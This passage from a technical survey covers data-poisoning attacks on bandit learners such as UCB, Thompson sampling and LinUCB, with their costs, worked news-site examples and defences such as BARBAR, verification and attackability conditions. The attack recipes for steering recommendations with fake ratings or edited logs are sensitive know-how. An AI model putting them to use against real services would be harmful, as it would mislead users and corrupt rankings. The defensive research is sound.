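This attacker needs few records when the target's mean is well above the bottom of the scale. Fake zeros lower a rival's average and count as pulls, which shrinks UCB's bonus for that arm. The bonus falls below the target's mean μ once the rival has 9σ² log T / μ² pulls. On the news site this is about 26 records for each rival, plus a few to offset any genuine scores already in the log. The attack that waits for 72 views needs hundreds of records because it lets genuine scores accumulate first.

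The cost rises steeply when the target's mean is close to 0. Even a rival with an average of exactly 0 has a bonus, which can exceed anything the target earns, so the attacker also has to praise the target. Let ρ be the level at which it holds up the target's average. Genuine rewards near 0 dilute the praise over T rounds, so this takes about T·ρ fake top ratings. Bringing each rival's bonus down to ρ takes 9σ² log T/ρ² records. The total is

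T·ρ + 9σ²(K − 1)·log T / ρ².

This total is smallest when the first term is twice the second. Two thirds of the records are then high ratings for the target, one third are zeros for its rivals, and the total is of order T^(2/3)·(K log T)^(1/3). For a target this close to the bottom, *Beyond Reward Suppression* proves that no attack that keeps UCB on the target in every round has a smaller leading term, and that the attacks using the fewest records must divide them in the same way.

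Its experiment also used MovieLens, with ratings of four stars or more counted as 1 and the rest as 0. The target film, Glitter, had 11 positive ratings out of 669. With ten films and a horizon of a million rounds, UCB recommended Glitter in every round after launch. By the paper's formulas, this took about 126,000 fake records, or 13% of the horizon, and nearly 90,000 of them were positive ratings for Glitter. When an attacker instead lowered the other films' rewards during the run, within the same 0-to-1 limits, UCB was still choosing those films nearly half the time after a million rounds.

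These figures apply to a learner that treats every record in its log as genuine and starts with few genuine records (five per film in the experiment). The paper leaves open how a larger genuine log would change the attack cost.

### Attackers that cannot see the learner's choices

The fake-data attacks need a running count of how often the learner has pulled each arm. Xu, Kumar and Abernethy (2021), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, designed a three-phase attack that does not need this count. Their attacker is weak in the sense defined earlier, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

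1. For C₁ rounds, the attacker sets the reward of every arm to 0.
2. For C₂ rounds, it sets the target's reward to 1 and every other arm's to 0.
3. It then stops, and all later rewards are genuine.

The opening phase makes all arms, including the target, look equally bad, so that the learner spreads its pulls evenly and collects many zeros from the best arm. Earlier attacks immediately made the best arm look worse than the target. The learner then pulled the best arm too rarely for an attacker limited to small changes to do lasting damage.

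Xu and colleagues simulated two arms with means 0.9 and 0.8 for 50,000 rounds, with the second arm as the target. Against UCB, they set the lengths of the two attack phases to C₁ = 34 and C₂ = 66 rounds. After the first phase, each arm has about 17 zeros. During the second, the learner pulls the target and collects 66 ones, which raises the target's average to 66/83, or about 0.8, its true mean. The better arm's average is still 0, and its bonus in their version of UCB is √(log T/17), which is also about 0.8. The target's index stays slightly higher, so UCB almost never pulled the better arm again, although the remaining 49,900 rounds were clean.

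In the table, μ is the target's true mean, and the cost is the number of rounds in which the attacker changes any arm's reward, whether or not the learner pulls that arm.

| Learner | Corrupted rounds, order of growth | Corrupted rounds in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | K log T / μ² | 100 |
| Thompson sampling for clicks | K log T / μ² | 100 |
| ε-greedy with a constant exploration rate ε | Tε/μ + K, up to logarithms | 300 |

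In each case the learner pulls the target in all but about that many rounds, with a probability that approaches 1 as T grows. For example, a constant rate of ε = T^(−1/3) gives an attack cost of order T^(2/3) against ε-greedy. The attacker needs to know the learner's algorithm and the target's mean, though Xu and colleagues also give a version that estimates the mean during the opening phase. Its attack cost is of the same order for UCB and Thompson sampling. When the target's mean is near the bottom of the scale, 1/μ² becomes so large that the attack cost is no longer sublinear.

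Xu and colleagues also prove that if a learner uses only each arm's average reward and pull count, and has low regret without an attacker, then there is an environment in which a weak attacker can force regret proportional to T by corrupting o(T) rounds. Averages give old and new rewards the same weight, so these learners cannot discount misleading early rewards.

Exp3 resists an attacker that commits to its changes before each pull. If those changes total at most C, they add at most about 2C to Exp3's usual regret bound, so the regret stays sublinear whenever C does. Ma and Zhou's attack defeats Exp3, but their attacker sees each pull, and only changes to the pulled arm count toward its total.

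### Testing an arm's rewards for consistency

The learners in these models accept every reward they receive. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) adds a statistical test. After each round, the learner computes the range from m_i − β(N_i) to m_i + β(N_i) for every arm. Without an attacker, all of an arm's ranges so far contain its true mean with high probability, so they share at least one point. If an arm's ranges share no point, the learner raises an alarm. The probability of a false alarm, over all arms and the whole run, is at most δ.

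The 2018 attack on UCB triggers this alarm almost immediately. Suppose the opening scores on the news site equal the true means, with σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Article 1 starts with a score of 0.5 and a range of 0.175 to 0.825. UCB returns to it in round 4, and the attacker, using a margin of Δ₀ = 0.1, lowers its average to 0.2 − 0.65 − 0.1 = −0.55. The new range, about −0.81 to −0.29, does not overlap the first. In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, the test detected this attack with high probability, early enough that the target gained few pulls.

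The test can also stop attackers that know about it. Wang and colleagues prove that it protects UCB and ε-greedy if the first reward reported for the first arm pulled exceeds the target's true mean by more than β(1). With high probability, an undetected attack then either fails to make the learner pull the target in nearly all rounds or has a cost proportional to T. This is because an undetected attacker cannot push the first arm's average more than β(1) + β(N_i) below its first reward. As β(N_i) shrinks, the average settles above the target's mean, so the learner keeps choosing that arm over the target.

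Wang and colleagues show that undetected attacks with a logarithmic cost exist if the first reward is less than β(1) above the target's mean. On the news site, β(1) is 0.325. If the site shows article 1 first, the learner is protected only when the article's first score is above 0.525, which happens about 40% of the time with normally distributed noise. For clicks, where σ = 1/2, β(1) is above 1.5 even with two arms, so a reward on a 0-to-1 scale can never be high enough to protect the learner. The protection also depends on the learner, since Wang and colleagues construct another one with logarithmic regret for which an undetected attack can succeed in every environment.

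The bound on false alarms holds only if the true means stay fixed. If readers lose interest in a story, its scores fall and the test may raise an alarm even with no attacker. Wang and colleagues also leave open what a learner should do after an alarm. One possibility is to verify a few rewards, as Rangi and colleagues propose.

### Evidence from deployed systems

Zeng and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and *Beyond Reward Suppression* test simulated learners, and none of them reports an attack on a bandit algorithm in a working service. The two MovieLens experiments come closest, but their only data from real people are average ratings. Each simulated viewer is an independent draw based on those averages, with no history or account.

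*Beyond Reward Suppression* cites researchers who watched Amazon sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups and refund their purchases in return for five-star reviews. This is evidence that some sellers have a motive and a method for adding fake records, but not that anyone has taken over a bandit learner. A shop's rankings need not come from a bandit algorithm, and praising one's own product is only part of the most efficient attack.

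Real services also differ from the models in ways that would hinder an attacker. Zeng and colleagues note that their model leaves out filtering, auditing and user identities. They also assume that genuine feedback arrives only for the arm the learner chose, but a restaurant also gets reviews from customers who found it on their own. In the worked example, the rival's average is 0.1 after 100 fake zeros. If 100 such customers then rate it 0.6 on average, its average rises to 0.33. If the number of these ratings grows in proportion to T, the number of fake records may have to as well.

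## Defences and what they can guarantee

Filters and audits may stop some false rewards before they reach the learner. The learner can limit the damage from the rest by changing how it chooses arms and how much it relies on their averages. The guarantees for such learners depend on whether the adversary acts before or after the pull, and on how its budget C compares with the budget the learner was built for. In this section, g_i is the gap between the best arm and arm i, so on the news site g_2 = 0.1 and g_3 = 0.3.

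### Why timing matters

A weak adversary fixes its changes before the pull, so any change to an arm that the learner does not pull is wasted. A learner can exploit this by randomising. Suppose the site picks one visit in a hundred at random, chooses the articles for those visits by a separate rule, and averages their scores separately. An adversary with a budget of 100 cannot tell in advance which visits these will be, so on average it changes their scores by at most 1 in total. The adversary therefore barely affects these averages, but the site needs a hundred times as many visitors to collect the same number of scores.

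A strong attacker can get around this defence. Once the site's main record rates article 1 poorly, the site shows that article almost only in the reserved visits. The attacker lowers article 1's score whenever it sees the article appear and leaves the other visits alone, so nearly all of its budget goes to corrupting the record that was supposed to be protected.

### Parallel copies of an elimination algorithm

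Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme introduced the first defence of this kind in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*. The defence builds on active arm elimination, a relative of UCB. The learner pulls the remaining arms in rotation and gives each arm's average reward a confidence width. When one arm's average falls below another's by more than the sum of their widths, the learner drops the lower arm permanently. This continues until one arm is left.

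The learner never returns to a dropped arm, so an early mistake is permanent. On the news site, with σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 visitors, a suitable width after n views is 0.57/√n. If the other scores equal their means, an attacker can make the learner drop article 1 by changing that article's first nine scores to zero. These changes total about 4.5 points, and the site then loses at least 0.1 points on almost every visit.

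If the learner knows C, it can widen its confidence intervals. The adversary can shift an average of n rewards by at most C/n, so adding C/n to each width keeps the true mean inside the interval. This works against strong attackers too, but it makes the learner slow to drop bad arms even when nobody attacks. Lykouris et al. avoid much of that delay by running a fast copy of the algorithm with ordinary widths next to a slow copy that the learner uses in only one round in C. The total corruption in the slow copy's rounds is about 1 on average, and at most ln(1/δ) + 3 with probability at least 1 − δ, so its intervals need only a little extra widening.

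The full algorithm does not need to know C. It runs about log₂ T copies (17 for 100,000 rounds), and each round goes as follows.

1. The learner picks copy ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), so it uses each copy half as often as the one before. Any leftover probability goes to copy 1.
2. The chosen copy pulls whichever of its remaining arms it has pulled least, and only that copy records the reward.
3. If the copy now drops an arm, all the faster copies drop it as well.
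4. If the chosen copy has no arms left, the learner pulls an arm that survives in the fastest copy that still has one.

Suppose a weak adversary has a budget of 30. Copy 5 runs in one round in 32, so it receives less than 1 point of corruption on average and will probably keep article 1 and drop articles 2 and 3. Those two articles are then dropped from the faster copies as well. If the faster copies had already dropped article 1 by mistake, they have no arms left, and the learner uses copy 5's choice.

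The regret comes mostly from waiting for the slower copy. The first copy that can withstand C runs in about one round in C, and it needs on the order of log T/g_i² pulls of arm i to drop it. Because it rotates through up to K arms, each of these pulls takes about KC rounds, and the faster copies may pull arm i in every one of them. With probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most of order

Σ_i (KC·log(KT/δ) + log T) · log(KT/δ) / g_i,

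where the sum runs over the inferior arms. The paper calculates regret on the corrupted rewards, but the clean version differs by at most C. Without an attacker the bound is about a factor of log T worse than UCB's.

Some regret of order C is unavoidable. If an adversary makes two arms with means 1 and 0 look identical for the first C rounds, the learner can only guess between them and loses about C/2.

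### Giving dropped arms another chance

The 2018 bound multiplies C by K/g_i, so even a little corruption makes it much worse when the gaps are small. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) gives a bound in which corruption instead adds a term that does not depend on the gaps. Its algorithm, BARBAR (Bad Arms get Recourse), never drops an arm, so one that looks bad still gets a few pulls and can recover. BARBAR works in epochs of increasing length. At the start of each, it estimates every arm's gap using only the previous epoch's rewards. It then pulls arms at random with probabilities proportional to 1/(estimated gap)².

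The random pulls force a weak adversary to spread its changes over the whole epoch. If its changes to any one arm total at most C_m in an epoch of N_m rounds, then with high probability they shift the arm's average by at most 2C_m/N_m, plus the usual noise. A total of 100 in an epoch of 10,000 rounds moves an average by at most 0.02. The next epoch uses new rewards, and in the proof the influence of old corruption shrinks eightfold with every epoch. The regret is at most of order

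KC + Σ_i (log T / g_i) · log(K·log T/δ).

BARBAR's regret therefore stays sublinear whenever KC grows more slowly than T. The paper gives an example in which BARBAR incurs regret of order KC, and leaves open whether another algorithm could remove the factor K in general.

The bound is of little use for short runs. In the proof, the learner pulls each arm about 1,024·ln(8K·log₂T/δ) times in the first epoch, or about 9,200 times on the news site. The second epoch would also give the three articles equal shares and needs another 110,000 visits, so a site with 100,000 visitors would split them evenly throughout and lose about 13,300 points. Anyone using BARBAR at this scale would need smaller constants than the proof allows.

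### Strong attackers with a known budget

The layered algorithm and BARBAR both rely on the adversary not knowing which arm comes next. A strong attacker can defeat the layered algorithm by lowering every score it sees for article 1. Each copy drops the article after on the order of log T pulls, so with log₂ T copies the attack requires total corruption on the order of (log T)².

Widened intervals do not depend on random choices, so they still work. Xuchuang Wang, Maoli Liu and colleagues analysed them for strong attackers in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, and proved that a learner who knows C has expected regret of at most order

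Σ_i log T / g_i + KC.

The corruption term in the regret bound is C for each arm in this analysis, compared with C/g_i in the 2018 analysis. To drop arm i, the learner needs the arm's confidence width to shrink to a fraction of g_i. The noise part of the width, of order √(log T/n), shrinks that far after about log T/g_i² pulls, and the corruption part, C/n, does so after about C/g_i pulls. Each pull of arm i adds g_i to the regret, so corruption adds regret of order C for that arm, whatever its gap.

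No learner can avoid the term KC against a strong attacker. Suppose one arm always pays 1 and the other K − 1 pay 0, and the attacker changes the good arm's reward to 0 each time the learner pulls it, until the attacker's budget of C runs out. The learner sees only zeros until it has pulled the good arm more than C times. Whatever order the learner tries the arms in, the good arm may be the last to be pulled that often, and by then the learner has wasted more than C pulls on each of the others. A weak adversary with the same budget could hide the good arm for only C rounds.

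### Strong attackers with an unknown budget

The simplest choice for a learner that does not know C is a fixed guess of √(T/K), about 183 on the news site. The regret is then of order √(KT), up to logarithms, if C is below the guess, but can be proportional to T if C is well above it. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* gives two methods whose regret grows more gradually with C.

In phased elimination, each phase is twice as long as the last. The learner assumes a capped attack budget, which halves each phase once it is below the cap. While the assumed budget exceeds the true budget C, the learner drops only clearly inferior arms. Once it falls below C, the attacker may cause the learner to drop the best arm. But in a phase where each arm is pulled n times, the attacker can shift an arm's average reward by at most C/n. When n is large, only an arm with nearly the same true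 mean can replace the best one, so the learner loses little by settling on it. The regret is at most of order √(KT) + KC².

The other method runs about log₂ T copies of widened elimination, with assumed budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on. A separate algorithm treats the copies as arms and learns which one does best. The regret bound is √(KC)·T^(2/3) if that algorithm is EXP3.P, a relative of Exp3, and KC√T if it is CORRAL.

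The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Its last column gives the budget at which each bound reaches T, for K = 3 and T = 100,000. Above that budget, the bound gives no guarantee.

| Defence against a strong attacker | Regret | Largest useful C |
|---|---|---|
| Widened elimination, C known | Σ 1/g_i + KC | 33,000 |
| Fixed guess of √(T/K) | √(KT) | 183 |
| Phased elimination | √(KT) + KC² | 183 |
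| Copies chosen by CORRAL | KC√T | 105 |
| Copies chosen by EXP3.P | √(KC)·T^(2/3) | 720 |

For large T, phased elimination has the best bound among the algorithms that don't know the budget C, as long as C is below about T^(4/9). Above that, the EXP3.P version has a better bound, which is still sublinear for some budgets larger than √T.

The paper also tested the methods over 200,000 rounds on ten arms with rewards of 1 or 0 and means from 0.9 to 0.45. The attacker followed the strategy of Jun and colleagues until it had used up a budget of 3,000, 6,000 or 9,000. Among the learners given the budget, widened elimination kept its regret sublinear, while UCB, plain elimination and the fast-and-slow pair from 2018 did badly. Among those not given the budget, the layered algorithm did poorly at 6,000 and failed at 9,000, where only the methods that choose among copies still had sublinear regret.

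The methods for unknown budgets performed much better in tests than the theory guarantees. Even at a budget of 3,000, all their bounds are larger than T. The learners held up against one particular attack, but an attacker that targeted their weaknesses might do better.

### Thompson sampling with an allowance for attacks

The same allowance of C/n works for a learner that chooses at random. Xu, Wang and Singh (2026), in *Corruption Robust Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits*, the published version of their 2024 preprint, give what they describe as the first robust Thompson samplers. For each arm, the learner draws a number from a normal distribution with variance 1/(N_i + 1) and mean

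(sum of the arm's poisoned rewards + C̄) / (N_i + 1),

where C̄ is the budget it assumes. Ordinary Thompson sampling has C̄ = 0. An attacker can lower the sum by at most C, so if C̄ is at least C, the attack cannot make the mean lower than it would be with clean rewards. With C̄ = 25, an arm gets a bonus of 1.2 after 20 pulls and 0.025 after 1,000. Inferior arms get the bonus too, but it fades as the learner pulls them.

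The expected regret is at most of order √(KT·ln K) + KC̄. A learner that does not know C can set C̄ = √(T·ln K/K), which is about 191 on the news site. The regret is then at most of order √(KT·ln K) for budgets up to that value, but there is no useful bound for larger budgets. One constant in the preprint's proof contains e⁶⁴, about 6 × 10²⁷, so the formula gives no usable number for any real run. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the constant is large and ran simulations to see whether it matters in practice.

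The experiments used five arms, 5,000 rounds and a strong attacker with a budget C of 25. The regret of UCB and ordinary Thompson sampling climbed rapidly throughout. Robust Thompson sampling lost reward in the first few rounds and very little afterwards, whether or not it was given C. As C increased, the regret of the version that was given C grew almost in proportion to it. The version that wasn't given C kept its regret low until C passed a threshold, then lost heavily. Its allowance was about 40, according to the formula.

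### What protection costs

As the earlier two-world argument showed, an attacker with a budget of about twice a learner's attack-free regret can make the learner's regret grow in proportion to T. Defences against strong attackers do not contradict this, because their regret is already high without an attack. A learner that is safe against every attack with budget C must have regret at least on the order of C in some environment where nobody attacks.

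The table shows how widened elimination performs on the news site's three articles. The width is 0.57/√n plus the assumed budget divided by n, and genuine scores are taken to equal their means. The last column gives the total change an attacker makes to the scores by setting article 1's to zero until the learner drops it.

| Assumed budget | Points lost with no attacker | Total change that gets article 1 dropped |
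|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 126 | 67 |
| 100 | 490 | 284 |
| 500 | 2,190 | 1,320 |

Whatever attack budget the site assumes, an attacker with about three times as much can still win, and the site then loses around 10,000 points or more. If no one attacks, a site that assumes a budget of 500 loses 2,190 points, compared with 18 for a site that trusts every score.

This trade also explains why C appears squared in the bound for phased elimination. Suppose a learner that does not know C has a regret bound of order T^a + C^b. Its regret without an attacker is of order T^a, so some attacker with a budget of order T^a can make its regret proportional to T. For the bound to hold, (T^a)^b must be at least of order T, so b ≥ 1/a, which is 2 when a = 1/2. The same reasoning applied to a bound of order T^a·C^b gives b ≥ 1/a − 1, which is 1 when a = 1/2 and matches the exponent of C in KC√T.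 *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* proves both limits. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) had reached the similar conclusion that, up to logarithms, a learner with the best possible worst-case regret when unattacked cannot keep its regret sublinear once C is of order √T.

BARBAR avoids this limit only because it assumes a weaker adversary. Its regret is of order (log T)² without an attack, and it still tolerates corruption of order √T. No algorithm can do both against an attacker who sees each pull before corrupting the reward.

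### Constant exploration

Zuo proposes a different standard for a learner that faces a strong attacker. Instead of regret, it measures what share of the best possible reward the learner still collects. The target is a total true reward of at least

(1 − ε)·T·μ_best − o(T)

for a small ε that the learner chooses. A learner that meets this target may have regret proportional to T, but the loss per round is limited.

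A simple rule achieves it. In every round the learner pulls each arm other than the current leader with probability ρ = ε/K, and otherwise pulls the leader. This exploration rate stays constant, whereas the usual ε-greedy learner lowers it over time. After about C/(ρg_i) rounds, each arm has at least about C/g_i pulls, and the attacker's whole budget is too small to reverse the order of the arms' average rewards. From then on the learner loses reward only through exploration. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and C must grow more slowly than T, but the learner does not need to know C.

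With ρ = 0.01, the news site loses 0.004 points per visitor to exploration, or 400 of a possible 50,000 over 100,000 visits. An attacker who cancels the gaps to keep article 3 in front alters rewards by about 0.005 points per visitor, or 500 in total. Against the ε-greedy learner with c = 100, the attacker needed about 340, so constant exploration offers little extra protection at this size. The difference is much larger with 10 million visitors, where the attacker needs about 50,000 points, compared with about 570 against ε-greedy.

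Zuo tested the rule on two arms that give a reward of 1 or 0, with means 0.5 and 0.2, over 100,000 rounds. The attacker had a budget of 1,000 and turned every 1 from the better arm into a 0 until the budget ran out. Learners that explored more found the better arm sooner but collected less reward afterwards.

The budget lasts for about 2,000 pulls of the better arm, since only half of them give a reward of 1. The arm's average then has to rise from 0 to above 0.2, which takes about 1,300 more pulls with genuine rewards. Recovery therefore takes about 3,300 pulls in all, or about 3,300/ρ rounds. The table gives the recovery time for several exploration rates.

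| ρ | Rounds until the better arm leads | Share of best reward, attacked | Share, not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | more than 100,000 | 41% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 67,000 | 61% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 33,000 | 78% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 17,000 | 82% | 88% |

For ρ = 0.05, the guaranteed share is 90% minus a term that becomes negligible as T grows. At T = 100,000 rounds, that term is still nearly a third of the total.

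Zuo also gives a smoother rule, the quantal response. The learner divides each arm's average by the highest average and pulls each arm with probability proportional to exp(λ × that ratio). With λ = 10 and clean averages of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the site would show its articles 88%, 12% and 0.2% of the time. The rule can meet the same target as constant exploration.

The share of the best arm's expected reward that a learner collects is a lenient measure when all the arms have high mean rewards. If the best arm has a mean of 0.9 and the target 0.8, a learner that the attacker steers to the target in every round still collects 89% of the optimum in expectation, although its regret grows by 0.1 per round.

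### Checking a limited number of rewards

All the defences described so far use only rewards that the attacker may have altered. Rangi and colleagues let the learner spend extra resources to check some of them. In any round, it may request a verified reward for the arm it pulled, through a secure channel or an audit that the attacker cannot influence. For instance, a news site could measure some visits itself instead of relying on the module that normally reports the scores.

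Secure-ETC (explore, then commit) is a simple defence that verifies every reward while it compares the arms. Once it has identified the best arm with an error probability of at most 1/T, it pulls that arm for the rest of the run. Changing later rewards has no effect, because the learner no longer uses them. The expected number of verifications is of order Σ log T/g_i², and the regret is of order Σ log T/g_i, the same order that a good learner achieves with no attacker. Both hold for any attack budget, even one large enough to change every reward.

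For the news site, with σ = 0.1, ordinary elimination on verified scores would need about 200 checks each for articles 1 and 2 and about 20 for article 3. The site would check about 420 of its 100,000 visits and lose about 27 points.

Rangi and colleagues prove that order log T checks are also necessary. If a learner makes fewer, say (log T)^0.9, some attack pushes its regret above order log T.

Secure-ETC has a small chance of still exploring when the run ends. It also never revises its choice, so it would keep showing the winning article even if readers lost interest in it. A second method, Secure-UCB, spreads its checks across the run of a UCB-style learner. Its number of checks and its regret are also logarithmic, but its guarantee still assumes fixed mean rewards.

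In these results, the learner can make as many checks as the gaps require. If the learner can make only B checks and the attacker has no budget limit, regret is at least of order T√(K/B) in some environment. The learner then has only about B/K reliable rewards per arm, too few to distinguish means that differ by less than about √(K/B), and choosing the wrong arm adds that much regret in every round. If each check counts as much as one unit of regret, their sum is at least of order T^(2/3) in the worst case, or about 2,150 for 100,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

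Defence is again easier when the attacker is limited. Secure-BARBAR, designed for weak adversaries, adds B checks to BARBAR. The learner verifies the rewards from the first B/K pulls of each arm and stores their average. In later epochs it keeps each arm's estimate within a set margin of that average. Secure-BARBAR's regret then grows with C only up to a ceiling of order T/√B, for a fixed number of arms and ignoring logarithms.

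Rangi and colleagues outline a way to get nearly the same bound against a strong attacker if the learner knows C. They leave open whether a limited number of checks can improve on the C² penalty when the learner does not know C.

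## Linear and contextual bandits: when the link between arms blocks an attack

Most of the learners so far rate an arm only by the rewards it has earned. A real news site may also have data on a visitor's age, location and reading history, and on each article's topic and length. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees such information, called the context, before each pull, and the best arm can differ from one visitor to the next.

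In a linear model, the context is a list of numbers x, called features, and the mean reward is a weighted sum of them:

x·θ = x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ + …

The learner knows the features x and has to estimate the weights θ, called the parameter. In some models the features describe the visitor, and every arm has its own parameter. Suppose the features are interest in sport and interest in politics. For a visitor with features (0.9, 0.2), an article with θ = (0.7, 0.1) has a mean score of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.65. In other models the features describe the articles, and all articles share one parameter, which represents the readers' tastes.

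With separate parameters, lowering one article's scores doesn't change the estimates for the others, so attacks work much as they do on plain bandits. With a shared parameter, each altered score changes the estimates for all the articles, which sometimes makes it impossible for an attack to succeed with only a small total change to the scores.

### LinUCB

The standard learner for linear rewards is LinUCB, which Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, designed for the Yahoo! front page. For a visitor with features x, it gives each article a the index

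x·θ̂_a + κ√(xᵀA_a⁻¹x)

and shows the article with the highest one. The estimate θ̂_a comes from ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty that keeps the weights from growing large. The matrix A_a records which visitors have seen the article. It starts as the identity matrix, and each view adds the products of that visitor's features, xxᵀ. The constant κ sets how much the learner explores.

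The bonus is large for a visitor unlike those who have already seen the article. If the only feature is a constant 1, the estimate is the article's total score divided by N_a + 1, and the bonus is κ/√(N_a + 1). This is nearly the plain UCB rule, except that the bonus lacks the slow growth in log t.

Li and colleagues described each visitor with six numbers. Five measured how close the visitor was to each of five groups of similar users, and the sixth was always 1. On a log of more than 33 million visits, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the features. The basic version of LinUCB gives each article its own parameter, and a hybrid version adds weights shared by all articles.

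### Editing a stored log

Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, studied the offline setting, with an attacker who edits the day's stored rewards so that the next day, visitors with a chosen context x* see a chosen article. Each article has its own parameter. The attacker solves

minimise the sum of squared changes to the stored rewards,
subject to: for x*, the target's index is at least ε above every other article's index,

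where ε is a small margin. The cost here is a sum of squares, unlike the attack cost in the online sections.

A standard quadratic-programming solver can find the smallest edit because the constraints are linear in the reward changes. The estimate θ̂_a is a fixed linear combination of the rewards. The bonus depends only on which users saw which articles, so the attacker cannot change it.

In one test with five articles, the indices for x* were 0.204, 0.097, 0.959, 0.507 and 0.818, and the attacker's target was the second article, which had the lowest index. After the attack, the indices were 0.204, 0.605, 0.604, 0.507 and 0.604. The attacker raised the target's index, lowered the two highest, and left the other two unchanged. To lower an article's index, it reduced the scores from visitors similar to x* and raised those from visitors with opposite features, since both changes lower the article's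 estimated reward for x*.

The attack succeeded in all 100 trials of this experiment, each with 1,000 stored rewards. The median ratio of the Euclidean norm of the changes to that of the original rewards was 0.26. Ma and colleagues interpret this as altering about 26% of the rewards, but the ratio does not measure how many rewards were changed.

The experiment on real data used a Yahoo! log in which 20 articles competed and a reward was 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The attacker could flip any of 8,000 stored rewards, and the learner then served 163,667 test visits. The attacker always targeted the article with the lowest index for the chosen type of visitor.

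| Chosen type of visitor | Test visits of that type | Rewards flipped | Test visits shown a different article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 5,508 | 82 (1.0%) | 53.9% |
| Middling | 106 | 9 (0.1%) | 7.5% |
| Rarest | 1 | 19 (0.2%) | 50.4% |

Every flip turned a non-click on the target article into a click. As in Liu and Shroff's offline attack, raising the target's estimated reward takes little change to the data because the target has few entries in the log.

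The 1% figure understates the change. From the reported ratios, the log held about 250 genuine clicks, so the 82 fake clicks equal a third of the genuine total. If the 20 articles shared the visits evenly, the target had about 400 views and a click rate near 3%, which the attack raised above 20%. A site that monitored click rates would probably notice. It might also notice that half of all visitors suddenly saw a different article, although in simulations this side effect shrank as the number of features grew.

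Ma and colleagues also work out when no edit to the stored rewards can succeed. If x* is perpendicular to the features of every past viewer of both the target and some rival article, the stored rewards contribute nothing to either article's estimate for x*. The bonuses alone then decide between the two, and the attack fails if the rival's bonus is too large. This condition on x* is rarely met when the log is long and varied.

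### Forcing one article on every visitor

Garcelon and colleagues attack a contextual learner online. Each arm again has its own parameter, and the attacker wants the learner to pull the target arm whatever the context. As in the earlier attack on plain bandits, the attacker replaces every reward from another arm with fresh noise centred on 0.

The attack still works because a mean reward of 0 for every visitor fits a linear model with all weights equal to 0. Garcelon and colleagues assume that true mean rewards are above 0 for every visitor, so the target is always the best arm under the poisoned rewards, and the earlier argument again applies to any low-regret learner.

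For LinUCB, Garcelon and colleagues describe the attack cost as logarithmic, although their explicit bound on the number of non-target pulls grows as (log T)². They also give an attack on LinUCB that needs no floor on the rewards. From the clean rewards, the attacker computes the largest lead over the target that the pulled arm could plausibly have for this visitor, and subtracts it from the reward. This attack's cost is of order log T, but the proof covers only LinUCB because the altered rewards drift over time.

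They tested reward attacks on LinUCB, linear Thompson sampling, ε-greedy and Exp4, a relative of Exp3 that follows the advice of a set of experts. Each run lasted a million rounds. On simulated data, the replacement attack made every learner pull the target more than 97.8% of the time on average, and a variant that shifts the real rewards did so more than 99.4% of the time. On MovieLens and on Jester, a collection of joke ratings, the average was above 94%. The lowest single result was 77%, for Thompson sampling under the replacement attack.

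Replacing rewards also makes the attack hard to detect without prior knowledge of the arms, because the false rewards have a fixed distribution that fits the learner's assumptions. In advertising, where most viewers ignore most advertisements, a mean reward near 0 would not look strange.

### One parameter for all the arms

*When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) studies the model in which all arms share one parameter θ. Each arm has a fixed list of features, and every pull gives information about θ. LinUCB now keeps a single estimate θ̂ and a single matrix A, and every pull updates both.

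Suppose a site describes its articles by two features. The first is always 1 and stands for general appeal. The second is 1 for a long article, 0 for a medium one and −1 for a short one. The readers' parameter is (0.5, 0.3), so a long article has a mean score of 0.8, a medium one 0.5 and a short one 0.2. The attacker wants the site to show the medium article, with features (1, 0).

If the site has only the long and medium articles, the attacker can report scores for the long article as if the second weight were −0.1, which gives that article a mean of 0.4. The medium article keeps its true mean of 0.5, so the site learns to show it.

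In a linear model, the lower scores for long articles imply that readers prefer short ones. When the short article is added, the second weight of −0.1 gives it an estimated mean of 0.6, the highest of any article.

| Second weight | Long (1, 1) | Medium (1, 0), the target | Short (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (true) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The rivals' estimated means always average exactly 0.5, so no value of the second weight puts both below 0.5. Lowering the scores of both does not help either, because a linear model cannot represent readers who like medium articles best. The learner instead treats the low scores as noise or as evidence about general appeal.

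An attacker whose total changes grow more slowly than T cannot distort for long the learner's estimate of general appeal, the first weight. A successful attack makes the learner pull the target in nearly every round, and the target's rewards then reveal the first weight. The genuine rewards dilute the attacker's changes, as they dilute a one-off boost to the target in a plain bandit.

### The attackability condition

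Wang and colleagues turn this into a general test. They call an environment attackable, for a given target arm, if a successful attack exists against every low-regret learner. Split the true parameter into a part θ∥ along the target's features x_K and a part perpendicular to them. The target's rewards reveal θ∥, so the attacker cannot change it cheaply. The attacker can choose any perpendicular part θ⊥ and wants the one that puts the target as far ahead as possible:

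maximise ε
subject to: x_K·θ∥ ≥ ε + x_a·(θ∥ + θ⊥) for every rival a,
x_K·θ⊥ = 0,
and the length of θ∥ + θ⊥ is at most 1.

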